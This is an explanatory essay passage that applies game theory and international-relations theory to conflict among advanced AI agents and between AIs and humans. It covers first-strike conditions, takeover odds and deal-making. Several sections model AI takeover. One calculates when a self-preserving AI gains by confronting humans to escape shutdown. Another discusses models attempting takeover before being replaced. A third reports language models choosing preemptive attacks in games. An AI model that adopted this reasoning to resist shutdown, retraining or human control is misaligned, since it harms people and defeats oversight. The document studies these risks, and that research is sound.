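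That makes the lag especially important. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to shrink as more developers enter the field and fill the gaps, and to grow if abilities improve in unpredictable jumps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists ways a developer could lose its lead. A competitor might steal the leading model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or train its own model on the leading model's answers. Cyberattacks, or the threat of them, might also slow the leader down. But developers may learn to stop such attacks, perhaps with the help of AI.

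These arguments don't measure the lag. The gap between two companies' published models wouldn't measure it either, because the relevant lag is between two agents that are both free to act and able to attack. A company might use its best model internally for months before selling it, and a thief who copied the weights might catch up overnight.

### What each agent would choose

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let the agents weigh costs and benefits instead of acting automatically. The leader then follows the attack condition, where p is the probability that its attack will be in time or that its rival won't bother to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning (W) to be worth far more than not trying (Q), and not trying to be worth more than failing (L). The closer L is to Q, the worse the odds an agent will accept. If W is 100, Q is 60 and L is 55, a chance of success of about 11%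 is enough to justify an attack.

If the second agent can only defend or ignore the danger, it should defend whenever there is even a small chance of being ready in time. Defending may waste some effort, but the agent may lose everything if it doesn't.

If either agent may attack or defend, the second one still does better to defend. Its attack would have to arrive before the leader's defence, which in the first example means fitting 151 days of lag and preparation into 50. Attacking would also leave it with no defence when the leader struck. The leader could defend too, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it would rather attack, because a failed attack would leave it in roughly the same position as a successful defence, surviving alongside a hostile rival.

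This last judgement assumes that the game ends after one round. Suppose instead that it continues after the failed attack in the slowed-down example. The leader fails on day 150 and starts on its own defence, which is ready on day 225. The second agent finished its defence on day 126, then turned to attack, and can strike on day 276. The leader is therefore safe with 51 days to spare, which is the original lag. The margin equals the lag whatever the numbers, because both agents need time for one attack and one defence, and the second agent started later. So between two equally fast agents, a failed attack does seem to do the leader little harm.

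Suppose a third agent trails the leader by 60 days and goes straight for an attack, while the leader is attacking only the second agent. The third agent can strike on day 210, 15 days before the leader's defence is ready. The leader is exposed in this way to any agent that trails it by less than the defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves expect an attacker to lose more from a failed attack as the number of agents grows, since more of them could refuse to trade with it. Their claim that the attacker would lose little is therefore only plausible for two agents.

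The model also leaves out deals between the agents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the second agent could prevent an attack by paying the leader, because the leader could take the payment and attack anyway.

### More rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a larger number of agents favours defence. An agent that wants sole control has to defeat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks, but a defence, once finished, protects it from all its rivals.

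If an agent has a 0.9 chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The table applies the attack condition when winning is worth 100 and failure is worth 0.

| Rivals to beat | Chance of beating all | If peace is worth 60 | If peace is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | attacks | attacks |
| 4 | 0.66 | attacks | attacks |
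| 5 | 0.59 | holds back | attacks |
| 10 | 0.35 | holds back | attacks |
| 12 | 0.28 | holds back | holds back |

Five rivals are enough to deter the agent when peace is worth 60. If the rivals make the world so dangerous that peace is worth only 30, twelve are needed to deter it.

The argument for defence also depends on a finished defence never failing. If it had a 0.9 chance of holding against each attacker, the chance that at least one of ten independent attackers would break through would be about 0.65. A larger population would then reduce both an agent's chance of winning by attacking and its chance of surviving by defending.

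The rivals must also be independent. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, a single method may defeat them all, and the chance of success stays close to 0.9. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in having many different kinds of AI. They admit that this variety could make it harder to align all the AIs by the same method, and that adding AI projects makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such agents at all.

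The chance that at least one agent attempts a seizure can still be high. If each of fifty agents has an independent 2% chance of trying, it is about 64%. But an agent that had to beat the other forty-nine, with a 90% chance against each, would succeed less than 1% of the time.

A failed attempt could still be disastrous for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could be civilian casualties of a long war between AI systems. They still think, tentatively, that several powerful agents are safer than one. If a tenth of such agents share human values, a single agent has a 10% chance of sharing them, while a large population will almost certainly include some that do. That helps only if those agents have enough influence to protect people before the fighting kills them.

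### When uncertainty calms agents and when it alarms them

According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has two reasons to be careful. Its attack is less likely to work, and somebody else is more likely to attack it first, which makes defence more valuable. They therefore suggest keeping AI agents uncertain about their rank and their rivals' abilities.

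Their first set of numbers can test this idea. Attacking takes 100 days, defending takes 50, and one agent is 51 days ahead, but neither knows which. Say that victory is worth 100, peace or a successful defence 60, surviving a failed attack of one's own 10, and destruction 0. Each agent chooses to attack or defend without knowing what the other has chosen. Averaged over the two possible ranks, an agent can expect the following:

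| This agent's choice | Rival defends | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 60 | 30 |
| Attack | 55 | 50 |

An agent that attacks a defending rival wins if it is ahead and fails if it is behind, for an average payoff of 55. If both attack, the one ahead wins, so each has an even chance of a payoff of 100 or 0. An agent that defends against an attacker is safe if it is ahead, but if it is behind, its defence comes one day too late.

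An agent that knew it was ahead would attack, since victory is worth more than peace. An agent that is unsure whether it is ahead will defend if it expects its rival to defend, but it does better to attack once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is attacking. If a failed attack were worth more than 20, attacking would be better whatever the rival did. So if failure does as little harm to the attacker as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein believe, uncertainty about who is ahead won't do much to restrain these agents.

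The table is an example of a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The term is associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains how the dilemma can lead states with compatible goals into competition and war. The problem is worse if attacking is easier than defending, or if nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition could easily hold among AI agents, because an agent that searches for flaws in widely used software can use what it finds to repair its own systems or to break into somebody else's.

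Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational players could turn a small initial chance of attack into a large one because each fears the other may attack out of fear. His best-known illustration is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

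*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models when peace can survive this kind of fear. Two groups choose between peace and attack in every round, and the first attack starts a conflict that determines what both receive. For each group, Q is the value of lasting peace, F the value of surprising a peaceful opponent, S the value of being surprised, and B the value if both attack at once. If both groups know all these values, peace can last as long as F is no higher than Q. B and S make no difference in this case, because neither group expects the other to attack.

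If each group instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth, it has to worry about the other's estimate as well. Peace between equally strong groups is then sustainable only if

Q − F > B − S.

The left side is what a group loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the right side is what it saves by attacking an aggressive one. The condition applies even when the estimates are almost perfect. In the table, the left side is 5 and the right side is 20, so peace fails the condition even though neither agent would want to attack a peaceful rival. Peace would have to be worth more than 70 to pass, whereas 55 would be enough if there were no uncertainty.

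This counts against keeping AI agents uninformed about one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that political scientists usually expect better information to prevent wars, but they think it does so by helping the two sides bargain, which their agents can't do. The groups in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model don't bargain either, yet small differences in what they know make peace harder to keep.

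Unequal strength can make peace easier in their model, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one has little to gain from a preemptive strike. But the weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a large lag removes that protection, so a clear ranking of AI agents would make peace easier only if the agents that are behind could defend themselves.

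Fear can also restrain an agent. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) analyse two sides that can each demand more of a disputed territory. If both make a demand, they fight, and if only one does, the other gives in or fights. When fighting would be very damaging, a side that expects a demand from its opponent prefers to stay quiet, and aggression comes from confidence that the opponent will back down. When fighting would do little damage and moving first is a big advantage, fear can make both sides more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström note that the prospect of heavy damage might not calm players who feared surprise attacks that led straight to conflict. A seizure of control by an AI agent would probably be more like such a surprise attack, since the attacker would try to disable its rivals before they could respond.

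An agent may also be unsure who else exists. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that has located a neighbour and knows the neighbour will attack it in every later step. Over two later steps, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. However, an unseen third agent might punish it for striking or help it if it holds back.

Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent thinks the chance of an unseen agent acting is 44.5% or less. Over two hundred steps, the limit falls to 3.9%, because an unseen helper could keep the agent alive far longer than a strike could. Above the limit, striking may still be right, depending on what the agent thinks the unseen agents would do. The result doesn't favour peace, because the limit is below one half for every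 other choice as well. But it means that an argument for a first strike based on only two agents may fail in a larger population.

### An agent that expects to be overtaken

Considering only a single round also leaves out the option of attacking later. An agent that grows faster than its rivals can wait without weakening its position, but one that grows more slowly may never have a better chance than it has today.

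Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of overcoming human resistance now, and this chance doubles every year. The number of powerful agents starts at one and grows by half each year, and once humans have lost, every agent is equally likely to end up in control. The first agent's chance of ending up in control rises from 4% to about 15% over the next four and a half years. It then starts to fall, because overcoming humans is already almost certain and new rivals keep arriving. If instead the chance of overcoming humans grows by half each year and the number of agents doubles, the first agent's chance of ending up in control drops to 3% after one year and about 2% after two. In that case, an agent that is going to attack should do so at once.

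An agent whose chance of seizing control is shrinking may rebel prematurely, attempting a seizure with poor odds because it expects worse odds later. This makes sense only if the agent also has very little to lose, because falling odds make attacking now better than attacking later, but not necessarily better than keeping the peace. If victory is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and the chance of success is 4% and falling, attacking now has an expected value of 4, and an agent that expects more than that from peace should never attack.

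Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI should be willing to pay to escape a constant danger of shutdown. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per step, and in each step there is a chance h that humans switch it off permanently. Alternatively, it can confront them, which costs it C once, always succeeds and removes the danger forever. With discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

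staying peaceful: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

For a far-sighted AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying peaceful is worth 50.25 and confronting humans is worth 99 − C, where C is the loss from conflict. The AI therefore gains by confronting humans if C is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. An AI with γ = 0.5 would stay peaceful even if C were zero and the chance of shutdown were 50% per step.

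Winning brings this AI no extra resources, so its only motive is safety. If h is zero, it has no reason to confront anyone. A rival that might destroy the AI would have the same effect in the formula as a human who might switch it off. If rivals raise the danger from 1% to 5% per step, the far-sighted AI should be willing to sacrifice up to about 82 for safety.

Assuming that confrontation always succeeds may make it look much more attractive than it is. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. With a 1% danger per step, the far-sighted AI would then need more than a 51% chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. With a 5% danger, it would need only about a 17% chance.

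Saklakov then argues that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, humans who know this will try to shut it down first. The AI can predict that, so peace can't last. Peace is possible if the AI would lose by confronting them. But he treats h as fixed in his formula. Frightened humans would presumably raise it, which could give a previously peaceful AI a reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the advantage and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that one agent with nothing to lose by seizing control could destabilise all the others.

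Developers may have a similar reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra motive to launch first.

An AI without a hostile rival can also have reason to strike first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a self-preserving AI that knows a new version will replace it may act against humans even if it isn't sure its plan will work. Developers retrain and replace models often, and *preparing for a warning shot* suggests that this could lead to clumsy or partial takeover attempts by models that expect their values to change before they are strong enough to succeed. Such attempts would alert people to the danger while the AIs involved were still weak. However, a model that expects its successor to share its goals loses much less by being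 replaced, and could leave the attempt to the successor.

### Language models in a security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how language models behave when they might be attacked. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The agents knew only how the outcomes ranked, from best to worst: attacking while the others did nothing, peace, everyone attacking, and doing nothing while somebody else attacked. Chupilkin ran 20 games per condition with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini).

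| Conditions | Games with an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent would make attacks more common even if each agent behaved as before, but individual agents also became more aggressive. In games with two agents, 79 of the 160 agents attacked (49%), compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in games with three. The agents also gave precautionary or preemptive reasons more often, in 34.4% of their private explanations, up from 27.9%. The clearest case was Sonnet, which never attacked in games with two agents but was involved in war in 30% of its games with three.

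The agents could only attack or remain exposed, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that larger numbers favour defence. A third agent added another possible attacker without making an attack any harder to win. The experiment therefore shows how adding agents affects fear of attack when it doesn't also add protection. Some of the agents may also have attacked for gain, because attacking a peaceful opponent gave the best possible outcome in any one period.

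When the agents were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, there was an attack in every game, and in 60 of the 80 games it came in the first period. Several agents reasoned that everyone would have a reason to attack in period ten, so there was no point in keeping the peace in period nine, and so on back to the first period. An AI that knows when it will be replaced could reason similarly, although it would also have to consider whether an attack could succeed, which the agents in this game did not have to do.

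Deadlines also seem to matter in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In one scenario, the models were told that their survival depended on striking first. Without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate anyway. With a limit of 15 turns, Gemini reasoned that its chance to act first was disappearing. In another game, a model hesitated because its intelligence about the enemy's plans had significant gaps, and a mistaken strike could start the war it was trying to prevent.

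Chupilkin's agents attacked least when they could send each other public messages, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises. Some GPT-5 agents proposed a rule that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one period in advance, so that neither side would need to fear a surprise attack.

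## Whether rival agents can make a deal instead

Rivals that can talk, as Chupilkin's agents could in some games, may agree to share what they would otherwise fight over. Each then has more to lose by attacking, which raises Q in the attack condition. Political scientists have long studied why states so often fail to reach such agreements, and much of their reasoning applies to any two agents that pursue goals and can hurt each other.

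### The puzzle of costly fights

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things. Suppose agents A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would cost A an amount c(A) and B an amount c(B). By fighting, A can expect p − c(A) and B can expect 1 − p − c(B). A peaceful division that gives A the share x is therefore better for both if

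p − c(A) < x < p + c(B).

This interval is the bargaining range. If p = 0.6 and each side uses up 0.1 in the fight, A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B can expect 0.3. Both sides therefore gain from any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The range is 0.2 wide because that is the total the fight would destroy.

A range of acceptable deals exists even when one side is much stronger. If A had a 95% chance of winning, it would still do better to accept a share of 0.9 than to fight for everything. So the attack condition can't fully explain a seizure of control, because it shows when attacking is better than the present situation but doesn't explain why the threatened side doesn't improve its offer.

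Fearon assumes that the agents can divide the resources in any proportion and that neither is risk-seeking. An AI agent might well break the second assumption. Suppose A needs resources on a huge scale to achieve its goal, so that half of them are worth only a quarter as much to A as all of them (a share x is worth x²). Fighting is still worth 0.5 to A, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to do as well from a deal. B would rather fight than give up more than 0.7, so no division is acceptable to both.

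The two could still avoid the losses from fighting by drawing lots, with a 0.6 chance that A gets everything. But if A lost the draw, it could still fight, which would be worth 0.5 to it instead of nothing. For this reason, Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over things nobody can divide are really disputes in which nobody can be trusted to accept the result.

### Disagreement about the odds

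Rival agents may fail to find a deal they both prefer to fighting if they know different things. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the total by fighting, then A wants at least 0.5 of the total and B wants at least 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no split satisfies both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

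For example, suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but only B knows how much the fight itself would harm B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that this harm is 0.3, in which case B would give up as much as 0.9 to avoid fighting, and a 40% chance that it is 0.1, in which case B would give up only 0.7. If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 for certain. If it demands 0.9, it gets either 0.9 or a fight worth 0.5 to A, for an average of 0.74. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of a fight that both would like to avoid. B could announce that the harm would be small, but it would announce the same thing if the harm would be large, so A learns nothing. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, talk alone changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not pick its demand at random.

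He illustrates the problem with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell notes that after a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength quite well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Sometimes a state learns more about its opponent and concludes that it would rather fight than concede what the opponent wants.

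### A promise that the stronger side will later break

Two parties have a commitment problem when they cannot bind themselves to a deal that one of them will later gain by breaking. This can cause a fight even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight today, but only a 0.1 chance from the next period on. There are eleven periods, and in each one the agent and its rival divide resources worth 1. Whoever wins a fight keeps all the resources from then on, but the damage leaves each side 0.1 worse off in every period.

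1. If the declining agent fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in each of eleven periods, or 5.5 in total.
2. If it waits, its rival will have a 0.9 chance of winning from the second period on. Fighting will then be worth 0.8 per period to the rival, which won't give up more than 0.2 to avoid it.
3. The most that the rival can credibly offer is therefore the whole of the first period and 0.2 in each of the other ten, which makes 3.

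The declining agent fights. (Fearon charges the cost of war only once. The figures are then 6.5 for fighting and 2.1 for the best credible offer, and it still fights.)

The attack leaves both sides worse off. If they had split every period 60/40, the declining agent would have received 6.6 instead of 5.5, and its rival 4.4 instead of 3.3. But the declining agent can foresee that from the second period on, its rival could get 0.8 per period by fighting instead of the agreed 0.4. Fearon stresses that such an agent attacks because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

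The speed of the decline is crucial. Suppose the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten equal steps. The rival can again give up the whole of the first period. In the second, the declining agent could still win with probability 0.55, so fighting for the remaining ten periods would be worth 4.5, and the rival has to offer at least that much to avoid a fight. With the first period included, the declining agent gets 5.5, exactly what fighting at once would bring, and in the later periods peace is the better choice. An agent that is losing ground slowly can therefore wait, because it stays strong enough to insist on decent terms.

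Powell traces two other kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. One is the surprise attack. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 by striking first but only 0.45 if B struck first, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A could then expect 0.65 from striking first, and B could expect 0.45. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no division can keep both from wanting to strike. The other is a dispute over something that makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Computing power is a similar prize for AI agents, since an agent that gives some up to avoid a fight will be weaker in the next negotiation.

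A rising agent can therefore have reason to limit its own future strength, because doing so lets it credibly offer more. In the eleven-period example, if the rival held back enough for the declining agent to keep a 0.35 chance of winning instead of 0.1, the rival's best credible offer would rise from 3 to 5.5. A company or an AI agent might limit itself by handing over some of its chips or accepting a cap on training, if the other side could verify it.

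*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon's theory is better at identifying when bargaining could easily fail than at predicting who will fight.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents might be able to come close to reading each other's intentions directly, which states can't do with each other's leaders. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player in a game submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

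In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. For example, each might get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Ordinary players who meet once will both attack. But suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other's, and both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack." Both then get 3. A player who submits anything else is attacked and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

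In principle, this also solves the commitment problem. A rising agent could show its rival a program that will keep splitting everything 60/40 however strong the rising agent becomes. The declining agent would then expect 6.6 and have no reason to fight.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, since changing one variable name would turn peace into war. Theorists have dealt with this by designing programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate. This idea is much harder to apply to today's AI systems. A language model has little readable code, and its behavior depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a contract. An agent would also have to know that the program it inspected is the one its rival is running, with no hidden copy elsewhere. Even then, the rival could retrain and make a proof about its old weights obsolete, and the commitment problem is worst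 when abilities are changing quickly.

Revealing code to a rival is also dangerous. An agent that does so may expose its flaws to an attacker, much as Japan would have weakened its war plan by revealing it. Trusted hardware that ran an agreed check and reported only the result would reduce that danger, but both sides would first have to agree on who builds the hardware.

### Merging goals

Two agents could build a single successor that pursues both their goals, instead of promising to respect each other's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects very capable AIs to reach agreements that leave each of them at least as well off as conflict would. In the most complete version, they read each other's code, negotiate and adopt one shared goal, so there is no longer a separate agent that could gain power and break the deal.

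Whether both agents gain from a deal depends on how their successor combines their goals. Suppose one agent wants telescopes and the other wants trees, a telescope takes the same resources to make as a tree, and each agent values every extra unit as much as the last. If the successor maximised 0.6 × telescopes + 0.4 × trees, it would build only telescopes, because each telescope adds more to the sum than a tree. The agent that wants trees would have been better off fighting. If the successor instead maximised telescopes^0.6 × trees^0.4, it would spend 60% of its resources on telescopes and 40% on trees, which is within the bargaining range from the first example.

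To merge, agents must each know their own goal well enough to write it down, and no trained model has a goal in this form. They must also hand their resources to the successor, and an agent that keeps some back may be able to overpower the successor. Current AI systems can't merge in this sense. Any estimate of how soon later systems could is a guess, and merging may be no easier for them than for humans until they are well beyond human ability.

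If two agents did learn to merge, their rivalry would no longer protect anyone else. The merged agent would have the strength of both and one fewer opponent, which would raise its chance of success p against everyone outside the deal, including humans.

### War between AI systems and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, who helped develop the Lag-Attack-Defence model, applies Fearon's theory to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein argues that the standard obstacles to a bargain would be unusually large.

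The winner of a war between humans and AIs would be hard to predict. AI developers measure abilities with benchmarks, but the scores don't translate into a chance of victory. There has never been such a war, some weapons that work on people would do nothing to software, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, because they find it hard to see an AI as an opponent. Suppose humans were certain of winning and expected to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what was at stake by fighting. They would refuse any share below 0.9. An AI that gave itself a 0.3 chance and expected the same loss would want at least 0.2. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so no deal could satisfy both sides.

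The odds of winning a war may also change fast. Goldstein gives three reasons: models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. But his evidence for sudden jumps comes from benchmarks, and by his own argument a jump in a benchmark score need not mean a jump in the odds of winning. A large shift in power over several years is better supported than an abrupt one, and in the eleven-period example peace was still possible when power shifted gradually.

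His last concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He gives these payoffs:

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often found limits that both could recognise without discussion, such as a river, a border or a ban on gas, which Schelling called focal points. These work best when both sides have the same kind of thing to protect. An AI system may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

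Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that there is a border to respect. He also proposes designing AI systems to reason more like humans.

Several of Goldstein's obstacles to a deal would be smaller between two AI systems. Agents trained in similar ways might estimate their chances of winning similarly, and they would have the same kinds of things to lose. They may therefore find it easier to settle with each other than with humans. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to act together against humans. But that variety would also make them more likely to disagree about the odds, and so to go to war with each other.

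### Trade as a reason for peace

Goldstein also recommends trade, because both sides would lose its benefits in a war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this into a proposal to give AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies have now.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company gains by replacing a model that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the law lets it do so. A model that expects to be replaced has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, and define an attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it.

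| | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs hold back | 3,000 each | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| AIs attack | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma from the program example with the payoffs multiplied by a thousand, and both sides attack. Legal penalties wouldn't help, because the AIs already expect to lose everything.

A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans may still make AIs work for them, and that the law transfers 1,500 from humans to AIs that obey. The AIs then obey, because they get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, leaving humans with less than 2,999, when they could get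 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also lose from such a right and gain nothing in return, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

A contract can leave both parties better off. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for a single sale:

| What buyer and seller do | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
| One keeps it, the other cheats | 0 and 5 | 2 each |
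| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Each side gains by cheating unless the victim can sue and a court can make the cheat pay, in which case both do better by keeping their word. The proposal therefore needs an enforcer stronger than either party to the sale. Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a contract not to go to war, since the winner could destroy the court along with the loser. They hope that AIs and humans will make so many ordinary sales, such as a vaccine for computing time, that neither wants to lose future sales. If each sale is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 sales are worth more than the attack.

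That number is too low if the sides fear each other. Once trade is worth more than 5,000, a side does best to hold back against a peaceful opponent. But it still does best to attack an attacker, because that brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Chassang and Padro i Miquel derived a condition for peace between groups with slightly different information, and under that condition peace would have to be worth more than 6,000, or 2,000 sales.

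Impatience is a bigger difficulty. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more sales. But discounting also limits the value of an endless series of sales to 3 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.999 that value is 3,000, and no number of further sales will bring it to 5,000. An agent with γ = 0.99 would need to gain more than 50 from each sale. The figures are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but whatever the figures, trade keeps the peace only if it is valuable enough within the period that the agents care about. They acknowledge that the argument fails if both sides know when trade will end, just as peace failed among Chupilkin's agents in games of known length.

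Trade can also help when power is shifting, because losing trade is a cost of fighting. In the eleven-period example, suppose that lost trade raises each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.22 per period. Fighting at once is then worth 4.18 to the declining agent. Its rival would give up as much as 0.32 in each later period to avoid a fight, so the rival's best credible offer is 4.2, and peace is barely possible. But the rival must still value the trade once it is stronger. If its cost of fighting had fallen back to 0.1 by then, its best credible offer would be 3 again, and the declining agent would fight.

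Humans are the declining side here, so much depends on whether AIs will still have a use for what humans can sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because people don't need chips to live. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, since people use energy too. The AI would then gain by taking over the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, letting humans "starve in the dark".

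They also cite research on human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is fair evidence that trade can reduce conflict between people who must keep living side by side. It is weaker evidence that trade would restrain an opponent that might one day replace everything its trading partner does.

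Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which considers the idea as an alternative to ever tighter control, says that giving legal rights to AIs that show signs of misalignment appears risky. One reason is that the payments shift power. An AI that earns computing time becomes harder to resist with each sale. Fearon's analysis is somewhat reassuring, since he finds that small transfers need not lead to war if none of them abruptly changes the odds of winning. But the courts could become too weak to enforce anything long before trade stopped being useful. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that could not reliably overpower humanity, so it does not apply to AIs that could.

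The two-player tables also leave out conflicts within each side. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, while everybody bears the risk of retaliation. Similarly, an AI that nobody wants to trade with gains nothing from peace, and its attack could end the trade that keeps the other AIs peaceful.

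## Alliances against the strongest agent, and against humans

Once there are three or more agents, two of them can ally against another. An alliance can stop the strongest agent from seizing control, but it can also seize control itself. Humans would be part of these alliances and rivalries too, and perhaps not one of the stronger parties.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

When a state grows dangerously strong, its neighbours can balance against it by building up their own forces or allying with other threatened states. They can also bandwagon, which means siding with the strong state in the hope that it will spare them or share the spoils. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected balancing to prevail wherever states want to survive and no authority stands above them. A state that helps the strongest power win has to trust that power once it no longer needs help. In the weaker alliance,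 each member matters more and has more say.

Very weak states are more likely to bandwagon, or side with the strongest state, because helping the alliance against it wouldn't change the outcome. Suppose the leader has strength 10 and the alliance has 8. A newcomer with strength 3 would tip the balance by joining the alliance, but one with strength 1 would only make an enemy of the leader. Humans who had fallen far behind AI systems would be in much the same position as the weaker newcomer.

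A balancing coalition is an alliance of weaker agents that stops the strongest from dominating. If the strongest agent expects one to form, its chance of success p falls, so it is less likely to meet the attack condition. But the agent also has a reason to attack before the coalition is ready, or to hide how strong it has become.

### Whether a coalition can keep up with a leading AI

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that coalitions would probably contain a leading AI unless it grew too fast for them. He draws partly on strategy games such as Civilization, where a small lead grows because more land supports more cities, science and soldiers, which win more land. An AI might keep growing this way for longer than human empires have, because large human organisations slow down as their members pursue their own interests and misunderstand one another. Millidge thinks a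 large AI system could avoid most of these problems.

When several people play against each other, though, they see that the leader's advantage will keep growing, so they join forces against the leader. Millidge expects AIs to do the same. The leader could beat any one rival but not several at once, and the likely result is a fairly stable group of powerful AIs.

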